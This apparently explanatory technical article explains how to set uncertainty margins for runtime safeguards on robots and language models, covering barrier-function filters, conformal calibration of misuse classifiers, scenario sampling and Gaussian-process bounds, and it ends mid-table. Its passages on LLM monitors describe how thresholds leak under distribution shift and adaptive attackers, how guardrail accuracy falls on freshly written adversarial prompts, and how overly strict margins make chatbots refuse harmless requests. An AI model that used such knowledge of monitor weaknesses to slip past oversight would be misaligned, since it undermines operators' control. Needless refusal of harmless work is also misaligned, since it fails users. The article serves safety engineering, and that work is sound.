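# Choosing uncertainty margins for runtime AI safeguards from finite data

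## What is an uncertainty margin, and why does a runtime safeguard need one?

A runtime safeguard is a component that blocks, flags or replaces an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use. It supplements the training and testing done before release. Examples include the filter that stops a warehouse robot from driving into a wall and the classifier that screens requests to a chatbot. Both rely on a model to predict where harm begins. Because the model is fitted to limited data, its predictions are somewhat wrong, so the safeguard has to act early. The uncertainty margin is the distance between the point where the safeguard acts and the point where the model predicts harm. Too small a margin lets harm through, while too large a margin keeps the robot from moving much and makes the chatbot refuse chemistry students' harmless questions.

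### A filter on a robot's actions

In control engineering, an uncertainty margin is often a distance in metres. A safety filter sits between a robot's controller and its motors, and changes each proposed command only as much as needed to keep the robot in a safe set of states. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides such a filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention, which replaces the unsafe ones.

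A runtime safeguard must do more than check whether the robot is breaking a rule now, because some states break no rule but leave no action that can prevent a later violation (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*). The safe set must therefore be invariant, meaning that from every state inside it, some permitted action keeps the robot inside.

Suppose a delivery robot rolls towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1 metre to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). If it is still at full speed 80 centimetres from the wall, a crash is already certain. An engineer who knew the brakes perfectly would set the filter to brake at 1 metre. In practice the engineer has a few dozen test runs, which are compatible with a deceleration as low as 1.5 metres per second every second.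 At that deceleration the robot needs 1.33 metres to stop, so a filter that brakes at 1.33 metres keeps an uncertainty margin of 33 centimetres. More test runs might reduce this margin, but they can't shorten the 1 metre the robot needs to stop.

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the same reasoning to dialogue. In its hypothetical example, a filter rewrites an assistant's advice in advance to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Most safeguards on language models are cruder than this filter and have no physics to rely on.

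### A classifier on requests

The usual safeguard on a language model is a monitor, which gives each input, output or action a danger score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage uses little compute and screens all traffic using the model's internal activations. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines the first stage's score with that of a separate classifier that scores the answer together with the request.

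A monitor's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it stops. If scores rise with danger, a lower threshold is stricter, so it reduces misses but adds false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show that a monitor can be set to control either rate, but lowering one raises the other. The block-all threshold, which stops everything, meets any miss-rate target but is useless, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a warning system for robots that fails to alert in at most a chosen share of unsafe runs, and whose alarm can also switch the robot to a backup mode.

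Developers choose the threshold using a calibration set of labelled examples kept apart from training. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their early test systems so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations. For the finished system, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over one month of traffic. Both numbers are false-alarm rates. Harmless traffic is plentiful, so this is the easier rate to measure. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets thresholds on benign traffic alone because operators can keep to a limit on false alarms. Neither number bounds the miss rate, because doing so requires dangerous examples.

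Suppose an operator runs a request classifier and has 500 labelled dangerous requests for calibration. The service receives 10 million requests a day, about 100 of them dangerous, and the operator wants a miss rate of 1%.

If 100 dangerous requests arrive each day, a monitor that exactly meets a 1% miss target will let through about one a day, or some 365 a year. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a single miss can do, which the percentage doesn't measure. One complete answer about a pathogen could be a disaster, while a year of missed insults is only a nuisance.

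At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the classifier stops about 5,000 harmless requests a day alongside 99 dangerous ones, so roughly one alarm in fifty is real. At 1%, it stops 100,000 harmless requests, and one alarm in a thousand is real. Test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* warns against reading much into precision (the fraction of alarms that are true) measured on them.

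An operator would have to label about 50 million requests to collect the 500 examples from ordinary traffic, because only one request in 100,000 is dangerous. Hiring people to write attacks, or downloading a public collection of them, is much cheaper.

### Why the training data suggest the wrong threshold

A threshold set just below the scores that the classifier gave to the dangerous requests in its training data fails on new requests, because the classifier learned from the old ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a model tends to overfit, so its errors are smaller on its training data than on the next case, and a cut-off based on the training errors is too optimistic. The gap can be very large. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guardrail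 model Qwen3Guard-8B reached 91.0% accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on 145 prompts newly written for the test. The public prompts may have been in its training data, but the new prompts were also subtler, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

A separate calibration set fixes this problem but leaves a less obvious one, because its 500 requests are only a sample. Suppose the operator picks the most lenient threshold that still catches 495 of the 500, for a measured miss rate of exactly 1%. On new requests from the same source, thresholds chosen this way will miss 1.2% on average, and the true miss rate will be above 1% for about 62% of the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. (These figures follow from a distribution that Angelopoulos and colleagues derive for thresholds of this kind, assuming independent cases and no tied scores.) The gap arises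 because the operator chose the most lenient threshold that this particular sample allowed, and the limit varies from sample to sample.

The operator can correct for this by setting a threshold slightly stricter than the sample seems to require. A threshold that catches 496 of the 500 brings the average miss rate down to just under 1%. For a monitor, the uncertainty margin is the difference in score between the threshold that the data seem to permit and the lower one that the operator uses. The formula for this correction comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any model's scores into error bounds.

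### Exchangeability

Nearly every such correction assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the next case in use would not change their joint probability. Less formally, if the cases were shuffled, nothing in them would show which one was new.

Suppose three requests have scores of 2, 5 and 9. Two belong to the calibration set, and the third has just arrived. Under exchangeability, all six orders are equally likely, so the new request has the lowest score with probability one third, whatever the scores mean and however poor the classifier is. The same reasoning applies to 500 calibration requests and one new one. A threshold that catches 496 of the 500 would miss the new request exactly when that request is among the five lowest-scoring of the 501, which has a probability of 5/501, or just under 1%.

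Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no outcomes, where "yes, no" and "no, yes" each have probability 3/8, and "yes, yes" and "no, no" each have probability 1/8. The first outcome carries information about the second, so they are not independent, but swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they are exchangeable.

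That is still a strong assumption for a chatbot. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases used for calibration and the cases seen in use, breaks it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a detector of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. The detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it was guarding. Flag rates can differ even between two collections of real chats. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. An adaptive attacker, who chooses inputs in response to how the safeguard behaves, breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because the next request then depends on which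 earlier ones failed.

Both problems affect the operator with 500 examples. If hired testers wrote the examples, the 1% bound applies only to requests like theirs. A larger set of the same kind would tighten the bound but would not make it more relevant to the requests that arrive on an ordinary day.

### Four forms of guarantee

"A guarantee of 1%" can mean quite different things for two safeguards, depending on whether the guarantee involves a probability and, if so, what that probability is taken over.

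A worst-case guarantee states, without using probability, that the safeguard works in every case within a stated set. Robust control aims for this form of guarantee, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as safety under all admissible disturbances. The robot that brakes at 1.33 metres will never hit the wall as long as its deceleration is at least 1.5. On a wet floor, where the deceleration might be 1, it needs 2 metres and hits the wall. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because that deceleration is outside the set. All the risk therefore lies in the choice of set. An engineer can at least write down the set for brakes and argue about it, but it is far less clear what the set would be for requests in plain language.

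An average guarantee, which the literature calls marginal or control in expectation, bounds the error rate averaged over both possible calibration sets and new cases. Catching 496 of the 500 gives the operator such a guarantee at 1%, and it requires only exchangeability. But the operator has only one calibration set, and the guarantee doesn't bound the miss rate for that particular set. If the cases are independent, about 44% of calibration sets lead to a threshold whose true miss rate is above 1%, and one in twenty leads to a rate above about 1.8%. Other sets lead to rates below 1%, which keeps the average within the target.

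A high-confidence guarantee bounds the error rate on new cases for all but a small stated share of possible calibration sets. It involves two probabilities, the miss rate over new cases and the confidence over calibration sets. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%, the operator has to catch 499 of the 500 calibration cases, which requires a lower threshold and causes more false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues recommend this form when a single violation is costly and there are enough calibration data. It also requires a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the cases must be independent draws from one distribution. The 95% refers to calibration sets, not to days or requests, so if the calibration set was one of the unlucky 5%, the threshold stays too lenient until somebody replaces it.

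These last two forms assume that the operator fixes the data in advance, looks once and stops, but real operators keep looking. Suppose the operator tests each day's traffic for signs that the monitor has got worse, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing is wrong and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 51%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes the general problem that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees once the decision to stop depends on the data.

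An anytime-valid guarantee bounds the probability of ever making the error over the whole stream of data, however often anyone inspects it and whenever they stop. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, build such guarantees from games in which a gambler bets against the hypothesis that all is well, on terms that are fair if the hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the gambler's winnings as a measure of the evidence against that hypothesis. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with one dollar and can never go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching twenty. An operator who raises the alarm at twenty dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the entire life of the system. A gambler who never bets also satisfies this guarantee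 but detects nothing, so whether the alarm comes in time when something is wrong depends on how well the gambler bets.

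## How does robust control set a margin?

Robust control describes the real system as a known model plus an error, assumes the error always stays within a fixed set, and looks for commands that are safe for every error in that set. The margin can then be calculated, because it must cover the worst effect of any error in the set. The delivery robot's margin of 33 centimetres was calculated this way, from a modelled deceleration of 2 and a set that allowed it to be as low as 1.5.

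Schoellig and colleagues combine all of the model's errors into a single disturbance term, whether they come from outside, like a gust of wind, or from fitting the model to too little data. The same mathematics then handles both, but someone has to supply a bound on the total.

### The barrier-function filter

A single braking distance is enough for a robot that drives straight at a wall. A robot that turns, carries loads and passes several obstacles needs a rule that works for any state and any command. A barrier function provides one. It is a function h that gives each state a number, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use a filter that permits a command only if

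h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state).

Here c is the uncertainty margin, measured in the units of h. The number γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) limits how much of its remaining safety the robot may use up in one step. With γ = 1 and no margin, the filter only checks that the predicted next state is safe. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that the filter intervenes earlier and lets h fall more slowly as γ approaches 0. If the proposed command fails the test, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that passes.

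The proof that this works is short. Suppose the current state is safe, so h is at least zero, and suppose the real next state has a value of h at most c below the predicted one. Then

h(real next state) ≥ h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state) ≥ 0,

so the next state is safe too, and the same argument applies at every later step. Trakas and colleagues call the shortfall between the predicted and the real value the barrier loss. The proof involves no probability and holds however crude the model is, but it needs two things. The barrier loss must never exceed c, and at every step at least one command must pass the test.

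A large c makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Let h be the distance to the wall minus the model's predicted stopping distance. When the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and is 1.6 metres from the wall, h is 0.6 metres. The filter checks ten times a second and γ is 0.5, so the predicted next value of h must be at least 0.3 + c. If the robot keeps its speed, it will be 1.4 metres from the wall and still need 1 metre to stop, so h will fall to 0.4. If it brakes fully, h will stay at 0.6, because the distance it covers equals the reduction in its stopping distance.

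With c = 0.05, the filter requires 0.35 and the robot may keep its speed. With c = 0.2, it requires 0.5 and the robot has to brake at about half force. With c = 0.35, it requires 0.65, which even full braking can't reach, so the filter rejects every command although the robot is still 60 centimetres short of the point where it must brake according to the model.

The smallest of these margins is enough to cover the weak brakes at this speed. If the real deceleration is 1.5, full braking takes h to 0.55 instead of 0.6, a barrier loss of about 5 centimetres. But even this margin fails nearer the wall. The model never predicts that braking will raise h, so no command passes once h is below c/γ, or 10 centimetres, and the filter allows h to fall that low. The engineer can fix this by using the weaker deceleration of 1.5 to calculate the stopping distance in h. The model then predicts that full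 braking will raise h by about 6 centimetres per step at this speed, which equals the largest loss the weakest brakes can cause. Both amounts shrink at lower speeds, so c has to shrink with them. This fix builds the 33-centimetre margin into h itself, and it works only because the engineer knows the figure of 1.5.

Trakas and colleagues assume a known margin that the barrier loss never exceeds and that leaves at least one passing command in every state. Their method for certifying a smaller margin from live data starts from this one. With no filter, the robot in their simulated maze violated the barrier condition at a rate of 55.7%, and its average trip took 42.2 seconds. The figures were 24.9% and 48.7 seconds with a filter but no margin (c = 0), and 0.0% and 54.4 seconds with the full margin. A violation means that h fell faster than the condition allows, which doesn't necessarily mean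 a collision. The full margin made trips about 12% longer than the filter with no margin.

*Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* (Cosner, 2025) develops robust barrier methods for several kinds of robot and finds that they often hurt performance by making the robot too cautious. Cosner then used machine learning to reduce the caution, though this may sacrifice the formal guarantee. According to *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025), robust barrier methods suit disturbances that have a hard limit which engineers can estimate tightly. They are too conservative if the estimate is loose, and they don't apply if the disturbance has no limit.

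### Tubes and small gains

The barrier filter checks one step ahead. Model predictive control plans a sequence of commands, applies the first and then plans again, so its margin has to cover errors that accumulate along the plan. Tube-based control surrounds the planned path with a tube that contains every path the real system could take, and keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.

Suppose each step can add up to 5 centimetres of position error. Over 20 steps the errors could add up to a metre, and a robot that kept a metre away from everything could not get through a doorway. Designers therefore add a feedback controller that steers the robot back towards the planned path. If the controller halves the deviation at every step, the deviation can never exceed 10 centimetres (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ...), so a clearance of 10 centimetres is enough.

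Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) build a safety filter from such tubes in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*. The filter lets a proposed command through unchanged if some safe plan begins with it. Every plan must end inside an invariant set, where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

The small-gain condition applies the same reasoning to stability, where errors can feed back and grow. The gain of a component is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. Engineers split the system into a known part and an unknown error that feed into each other, and assume only a limit on the error's gain. If the product of the two gains is below 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop. With a gain of 4 for the known part and at most 0.2 for the error, the product is at most 0.8, and the repeated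 passes add up to at most five times the original disturbance. With an error gain of 0.25, the product reaches 1 and the condition no longer guarantees stability. The margin is the gap between the product and 1. Schoellig and colleagues describe how engineers apply this argument to neural networks by rescaling each layer's weights during training, which limits how strongly the network's output can respond to a change in its input.

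### Fitting a linear model to finite data

All of these calculations started from a bound an engineer already had, such as a deceleration of at least 1.5 or an error of at most 5 centimetres per step. Getting such a bound from data also requires an assumption about cases the data doesn't include.

The theory is most complete for linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state, plus another matrix times the command, plus noise. Engineers estimate the matrices by least squares, choosing the ones that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, illustrate the method's accuracy with a system that has one state variable. Its next value is *a* times the current value plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where *a* is unknown and lies between −1 and 1. After a long run of *n* steps,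 the error in the estimate of *a* is roughly normal with variance (1 − *a*²)/*n*. If *a* is 0.9, the estimate is within about 0.027 of the true value with 95% confidence after 1,000 steps, and within about 0.014 after 4,000. The error shrinks as one over the square root of *n*, so halving the margin takes four times as much data.

These figures come from an approximation that becomes exact only as n goes to infinity. Finite-sample bounds hold at a stated n, but Tsiamis and colleagues warn that the numerical constants in these bounds are typically much larger. *Joint learning of a network of linear dynamical systems* (2025) gives such a bound for a stable system with d state variables. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimated matrix is at most √((d + log(1/δ))/n) times a constant that depends on how stable the system is. Since δ appears only inside a logarithm, raising the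 confidence level requires little extra data, while adding state variables requires more.

Such bounds can be much looser than the data warrant. *CLT-Optimal Parameter Error Bounds for Linear System Identification* (Zhou and Tu, 2026) shows that, for some systems, the best existing bounds overstate the squared error by a factor equal to the number of state variables. With 25 variables, a margin based on such a bound would be five times too wide. This can happen when noise affects some variables far more than others. The paper proves sharper bounds for stable systems and for data from many separate runs.

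An engineer who uses these results must know beforehand that the system is linear, or close enough to linear near its operating point, and that the noise is independent from step to step and rarely extreme. The usual results also require the system to be stable without control, although *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (2017) obtained the same scaling for unstable systems, except for one pathological class. The data must also cover every part of the system's behaviour. A robot that has only braked gently provides little information about its emergency brakes, however many hours it has run.

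The bounds are also hard to use because they depend on unknown properties of the system that the engineer is trying to estimate. Tsiamis and colleagues partly solve this problem with a confidence region that the engineer can compute from the data once the size of the noise is known. The region is narrow in directions that the data cover well and wide in the others.

Even a perfect estimate of the matrices would leave some margin to cover noise. Schoellig and colleagues write the total error at each step as the matrix errors times the current state and command, plus the noise. More data shrink the matrix errors but not the noise. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no tube of finite width is certain to contain it, and the engineer has to get a hard limit on the noise from another source. The worst-case guarantee also becomes a high-confidence one, because there is a chance of δ that the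 true matrices lie outside the estimated set.

### Limiting how fast the error can change

For nonlinear systems, engineers often assume a Lipschitz bound, which means the model's error changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state or command. Suppose tests at 1 metre per second showed an error of 2 centimetres, and L is 3 centimetres for each metre per second. At 2 metres per second, the error can be at most 5 centimetres. The bound widens with distance from the nearest measurement, so the measurements have to cover the whole region in which the system will operate. A grid with ten values per variable needs 100 measurements for two variables, and a trillion for the 12 variables of the F-16 fighter model that *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses as a test case.

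The engineer must know L beforehand, because data alone can't establish it. Two measurements can show that the error changes at least so fast somewhere between them, but they can't rule out a sharper change elsewhere. When the model is a neural network, an engineer can calculate an upper limit on its rate of change from its weights. That limits the model's predictions, though, and the rate at which the real system changes is still an assumption. Frauenknecht and colleagues make this assumption about the real dynamics in order to prove that their tubes are wide enough, and they tested a simplified version of the filter. (Gaussian-process models replace the hard limit with a probabilistic assumption about smoothness.)

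### Sampling errors instead of bounding them

The scenario approach uses samples of the error instead of an error set. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) gave an early version. The engineer collects N independent samples and chooses the design with the best objective value among those that would have been safe for every sample. The engineer still needs to know how often that design will fail on new errors.

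Let V be the probability that a new error breaks the design, and let n be the number of design parameters that the engineer was free to adjust. If the design problem is convex (roughly, if a mixture of two acceptable designs is always acceptable), then the bound from Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, is

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to n − 1.

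The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than n heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For one class of problems the two sides are equal, so nobody can improve the bound without adding assumptions.

In the simplest case, the only design parameter is the margin c, and the smallest safe choice is the largest barrier loss in the sample. The sum then reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ. With 299 samples, the engineer can be 95% confident that new losses will exceed c at most 1% of the time. With ten design parameters, the same guarantee takes about 1,570 samples, because a design with more parameters can fit the sampled errors more closely. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, quote a simpler rule that is always sufficient, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n), where n is the number of design parameters and β is the permitted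 chance of drawing a misleading sample. This rule gives 800 samples for one parameter and 2,600 for ten.

Here too, higher confidence takes relatively few extra samples. Going from 95% to 99.9999% raises the number from 299 to 1,375. Lowering the violation probability ε takes many more, since N grows in proportion to 1/ε, and a robot that takes many steps needs a very low ε. Teuwen and colleagues use the fact that the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps stays below p if the chance of violation at each step is below 1 − (1 − p)^(1/K). For a 1% chance over 1,000 steps, which is under two minutes for a robot that checks ten times a second, the limit per step is about one in 100,000. Setting c to the largest recorded loss would then take about 300,000 samples at 95% confidence.

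The scenario approach works for errors of any size and any distribution, but the engineer must know that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the errors in use. The choice of margin can change that distribution. Trakas and colleagues point out that c influences the commands and the commands influence the losses, so losses recorded under a wide margin may not resemble those under a narrow one.

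Zieglmeier and colleagues deal with part of this problem by storing prediction errors while their controller runs and drawing scenarios at random from the stored errors. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and of a pair of water tanks, their method broke far fewer constraints than the same controller without scenarios. However, drawing more scenarios adds no information about errors that haven't been stored.

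If the problem is not convex, the number of design parameters no longer determines the bound. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) describes replacing that number with the size of the smallest group of samples that alone would have led to the same design. The engineer can find this size only after solving the problem, and it may be very hard to compute.

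### The backup controller

When no command passes the filter's test, the robot still needs a command to follow. The Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s, keeps a backup controller ready to supply one. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its traditional form. An unverified advanced controller runs the system most of the time. A decision module monitors the state and switches to a simpler baseline controller when danger is near. Engineers certify the module and the baseline controller in advance, so the system stays safe even if the advanced controller has bugs.

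The two controllers need not do the same job, which makes the arrangement attractive for machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the safe controller be simple, verified and able to maintain or recover safety. A learned controller can steer the delivery robot through a crowd even if its backup can only brake. The backup in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

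The decision module has its own margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. A common rule is to shrink this set by the furthest the state can move between two checks and switch to the baseline controller as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. The delivery robot covers up to 20 centimetres between checks and needs 1.33 metres to stop with its weakest brakes, so the module should switch at 1.53 metres.

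Engineers disagree about whether they must verify the backup in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes one school that relies mostly on proofs about the backup and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second view and replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. In its case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s, and the architecture provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Checking during operation widens the choice of backups considerably, because many controllers that work well in practice are too complicated to verify beforehand.

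At each step, the filter from Cherenson and colleagues considers several times at which it could switch to a backup policy. It simulates many possible futures for each and chooses the latest time for which the estimated chance of failure is low enough. If no time qualifies, it keeps its previous choice. To allow for a difference between simulated and real disturbances, the filter also counts a simulated run as a failure if it comes too close to the unsafe region. The required clearance is a Lipschitz constant times the largest difference that the engineers expect. They must know that difference beforehand or, as Cherenson and colleagues suggest, treat it as a tuning parameter. The backup policy must also be able to keep the system inside a known safe set with high probability.

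A backup therefore doesn't remove the need for a correct error set. On the wet floor, the delivery robot's filter and its backup would both fail because they rely on the same figure for the brakes.

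## How do Gaussian-process confidence bounds set a margin?

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Engineers use one to predict an unknown function from a few noisy measurements. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation, which is small near the measurements and grows farther from them. A safeguard can set its margin to β (beta) times this standard deviation, which makes the margin wider where there is less data. The hard part of the method is choosing β.

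### From prior to posterior

Suppose the delivery robot always starts braking 55 centimetres from the wall, and an engineer wants to know how much clearance remains when it stops. The unknown function f gives the clearance in centimetres for each speed. A negative value means the robot hits the wall.

The engineer first chooses a prior, which describes the functions that seem plausible before any test. It has a mean, usually zero everywhere, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at inputs x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

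k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here s is the prior standard deviation of the clearance at any one speed. The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation between two clearances fades as their speeds move apart. Under a Gaussian process, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, so Bayes' rule gives the updated distribution, the posterior, in closed form. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, derive its mean μ and standard deviation σ:

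μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

The vector y holds the measurements and λ is the variance of their noise. K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured input, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose s is 20 centimetres, ℓ is 0.5 metres per second and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. One test at 1 metre per second gives a measured clearance of 30 centimetres. The posterior mean at that speed is then 29.7 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 2.0 centimetres. At 1.25 metres per second, the mean is 26.2 centimetres and the standard deviation is 9.6 centimetres. At 1.5 metres per second, they are 18.0 and 16.0 centimetres.

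The formula for σ doesn't contain the measured values y. As long as the kernel stays fixed, the standard deviation depends on where the engineer measured, so a surprising result doesn't widen the margin. In practice, engineers usually fit s, ℓ and λ to data by maximising the probability of the measurements. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this search can stop at a poor local solution.

### Acting on the lower bound

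The safeguard permits an input x only if

μ(x) − β σ(x) ≥ the safety limit,

which makes β σ(x) the uncertainty margin. In the example the limit is zero clearance. After the single test, β = 3 permits speeds up to 1.23 metres per second, β = 2 up to 1.33, and β = 1 up to 1.54. At the modelled deceleration of 2, the robot hits the wall at any speed above 1.48, so β = 1 would permit a crash. (The same band can also supply the margin in a barrier-function filter.)

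The best-known algorithm built on this rule is SafeOpt, from 2015. It performs Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to search for a system's best setting in few trials. Every trial must be safe because it runs on the real system. SafeOpt starts from a setting that the engineer knows to be safe. At each step it finds the settings with a lower bound above the limit. Among these it considers the ones that might be the best and the ones that might show further settings to be safe, and it tries the one with the widest band. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

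### Two meanings of the same band

The Bayesian interpretation treats the true function as a random draw from the prior. Given the data, the function's value at any one input has about a 2.3% chance of lying below μ − 2σ. β = 2 is therefore a reasonable choice for a single input, but a safeguard that checks many inputs needs a larger value. The 2.3% figure is correct only if the prior is correct, and an engineer who picks a standard kernel for convenience has little reason to believe that the resulting prior describes how the brakes behave.

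In the frequentist interpretation, the true function is fixed and unknown, and only the measurement noise is random. Fiedler and colleagues argue that SafeOpt needs this interpretation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the band must contain the function at every input and after every measurement. This anytime-valid guarantee holds even though the algorithm uses earlier results to choose each new input.

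Such a band requires some restriction on the function, usually a bound on its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This function space contains weighted sums of kernel bumps, α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + …, and their limits. The squared norm of a weighted sum is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes the norm as a measure of complexity, because rapid variation increases it. With s = 1, a function that falls from +1 to −1 over one length scale has a norm of at least 2.25. If it falls that far over a tenth of a length scale, the norm is at least 20.

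The two readings make incompatible assumptions. Scampicchio and colleagues note that a function drawn from the Gaussian process lies outside the kernel's function space with probability one. An engineer therefore can't use the prior to justify a norm bound, or a norm bound to justify the prior.

### The factor for a fixed function

With noise-free measurements, β can simply equal the function's norm. Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser (2024), in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression*, state this result as

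|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ σ(x).

The prediction μ(x) is a weighted sum of measured values, so in the kernel's function space, the prediction error is the inner product of f with another function. That function depends only on x and the measured inputs, and its norm is σ(x). An inner product can't exceed the product of the two norms, so the error is at most the norm of f times σ(x).

Noise adds a second term. Fiedler and colleagues take the following factor from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

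β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ ).

B is an upper bound on the norm of f, which the engineer must supply. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. K and I are the matrices from the regression, and λ is the noise variance that the engineer entered there. The determinant grows as the measurements cover more of the input space. δ is the permitted probability that the band ever fails to contain f.

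Suppose B = 10, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, s = 1 and δ = 0.01, and ten measurements are so far apart that their values are almost uncorrelated. K is then close to the identity matrix, so ln det(I + K/λ) is about 10 × ln 101, or 46.2. Subtracting 2 ln δ adds 9.2, and the square root of the total is 7.4, which gives β = 17.4. If all ten measurements were at the same input, β would be 14.0.

Published implementations of SafeOpt set β to a constant of 2, 3 or 4, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no implementation before their own that used a valid factor. In this example, the valid band is six times as wide as the band with β = 3 and nine times as wide as the band with β = 2. Even with B = 0, the second term would exceed 3.

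### What happens with β = 2

Fiedler and colleagues tested the customary value, β = 2, on 100 random functions, each with a norm of 10. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and ran the regression with the correct kernel. On average, the band failed to contain the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely. The test was hard in one respect, because the band had to hold from −2 to 2 but the measurements came only from the interval between 0 and 1.

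Every trial can be safe even when the band fails, because the function may leave the band only at inputs the algorithm never tries. In a second experiment, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function. When β was 2, at least one unsafe input was tried in 2,862 runs. There were no such runs with the valid factor, the true norm and δ = 0.01, but there were 1,338 when they entered a norm of 2.5 instead of 10.

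That function was the worst of a set of 100. The results for the whole set also show what the valid factor costs:

| SafeOpt setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm entered as 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
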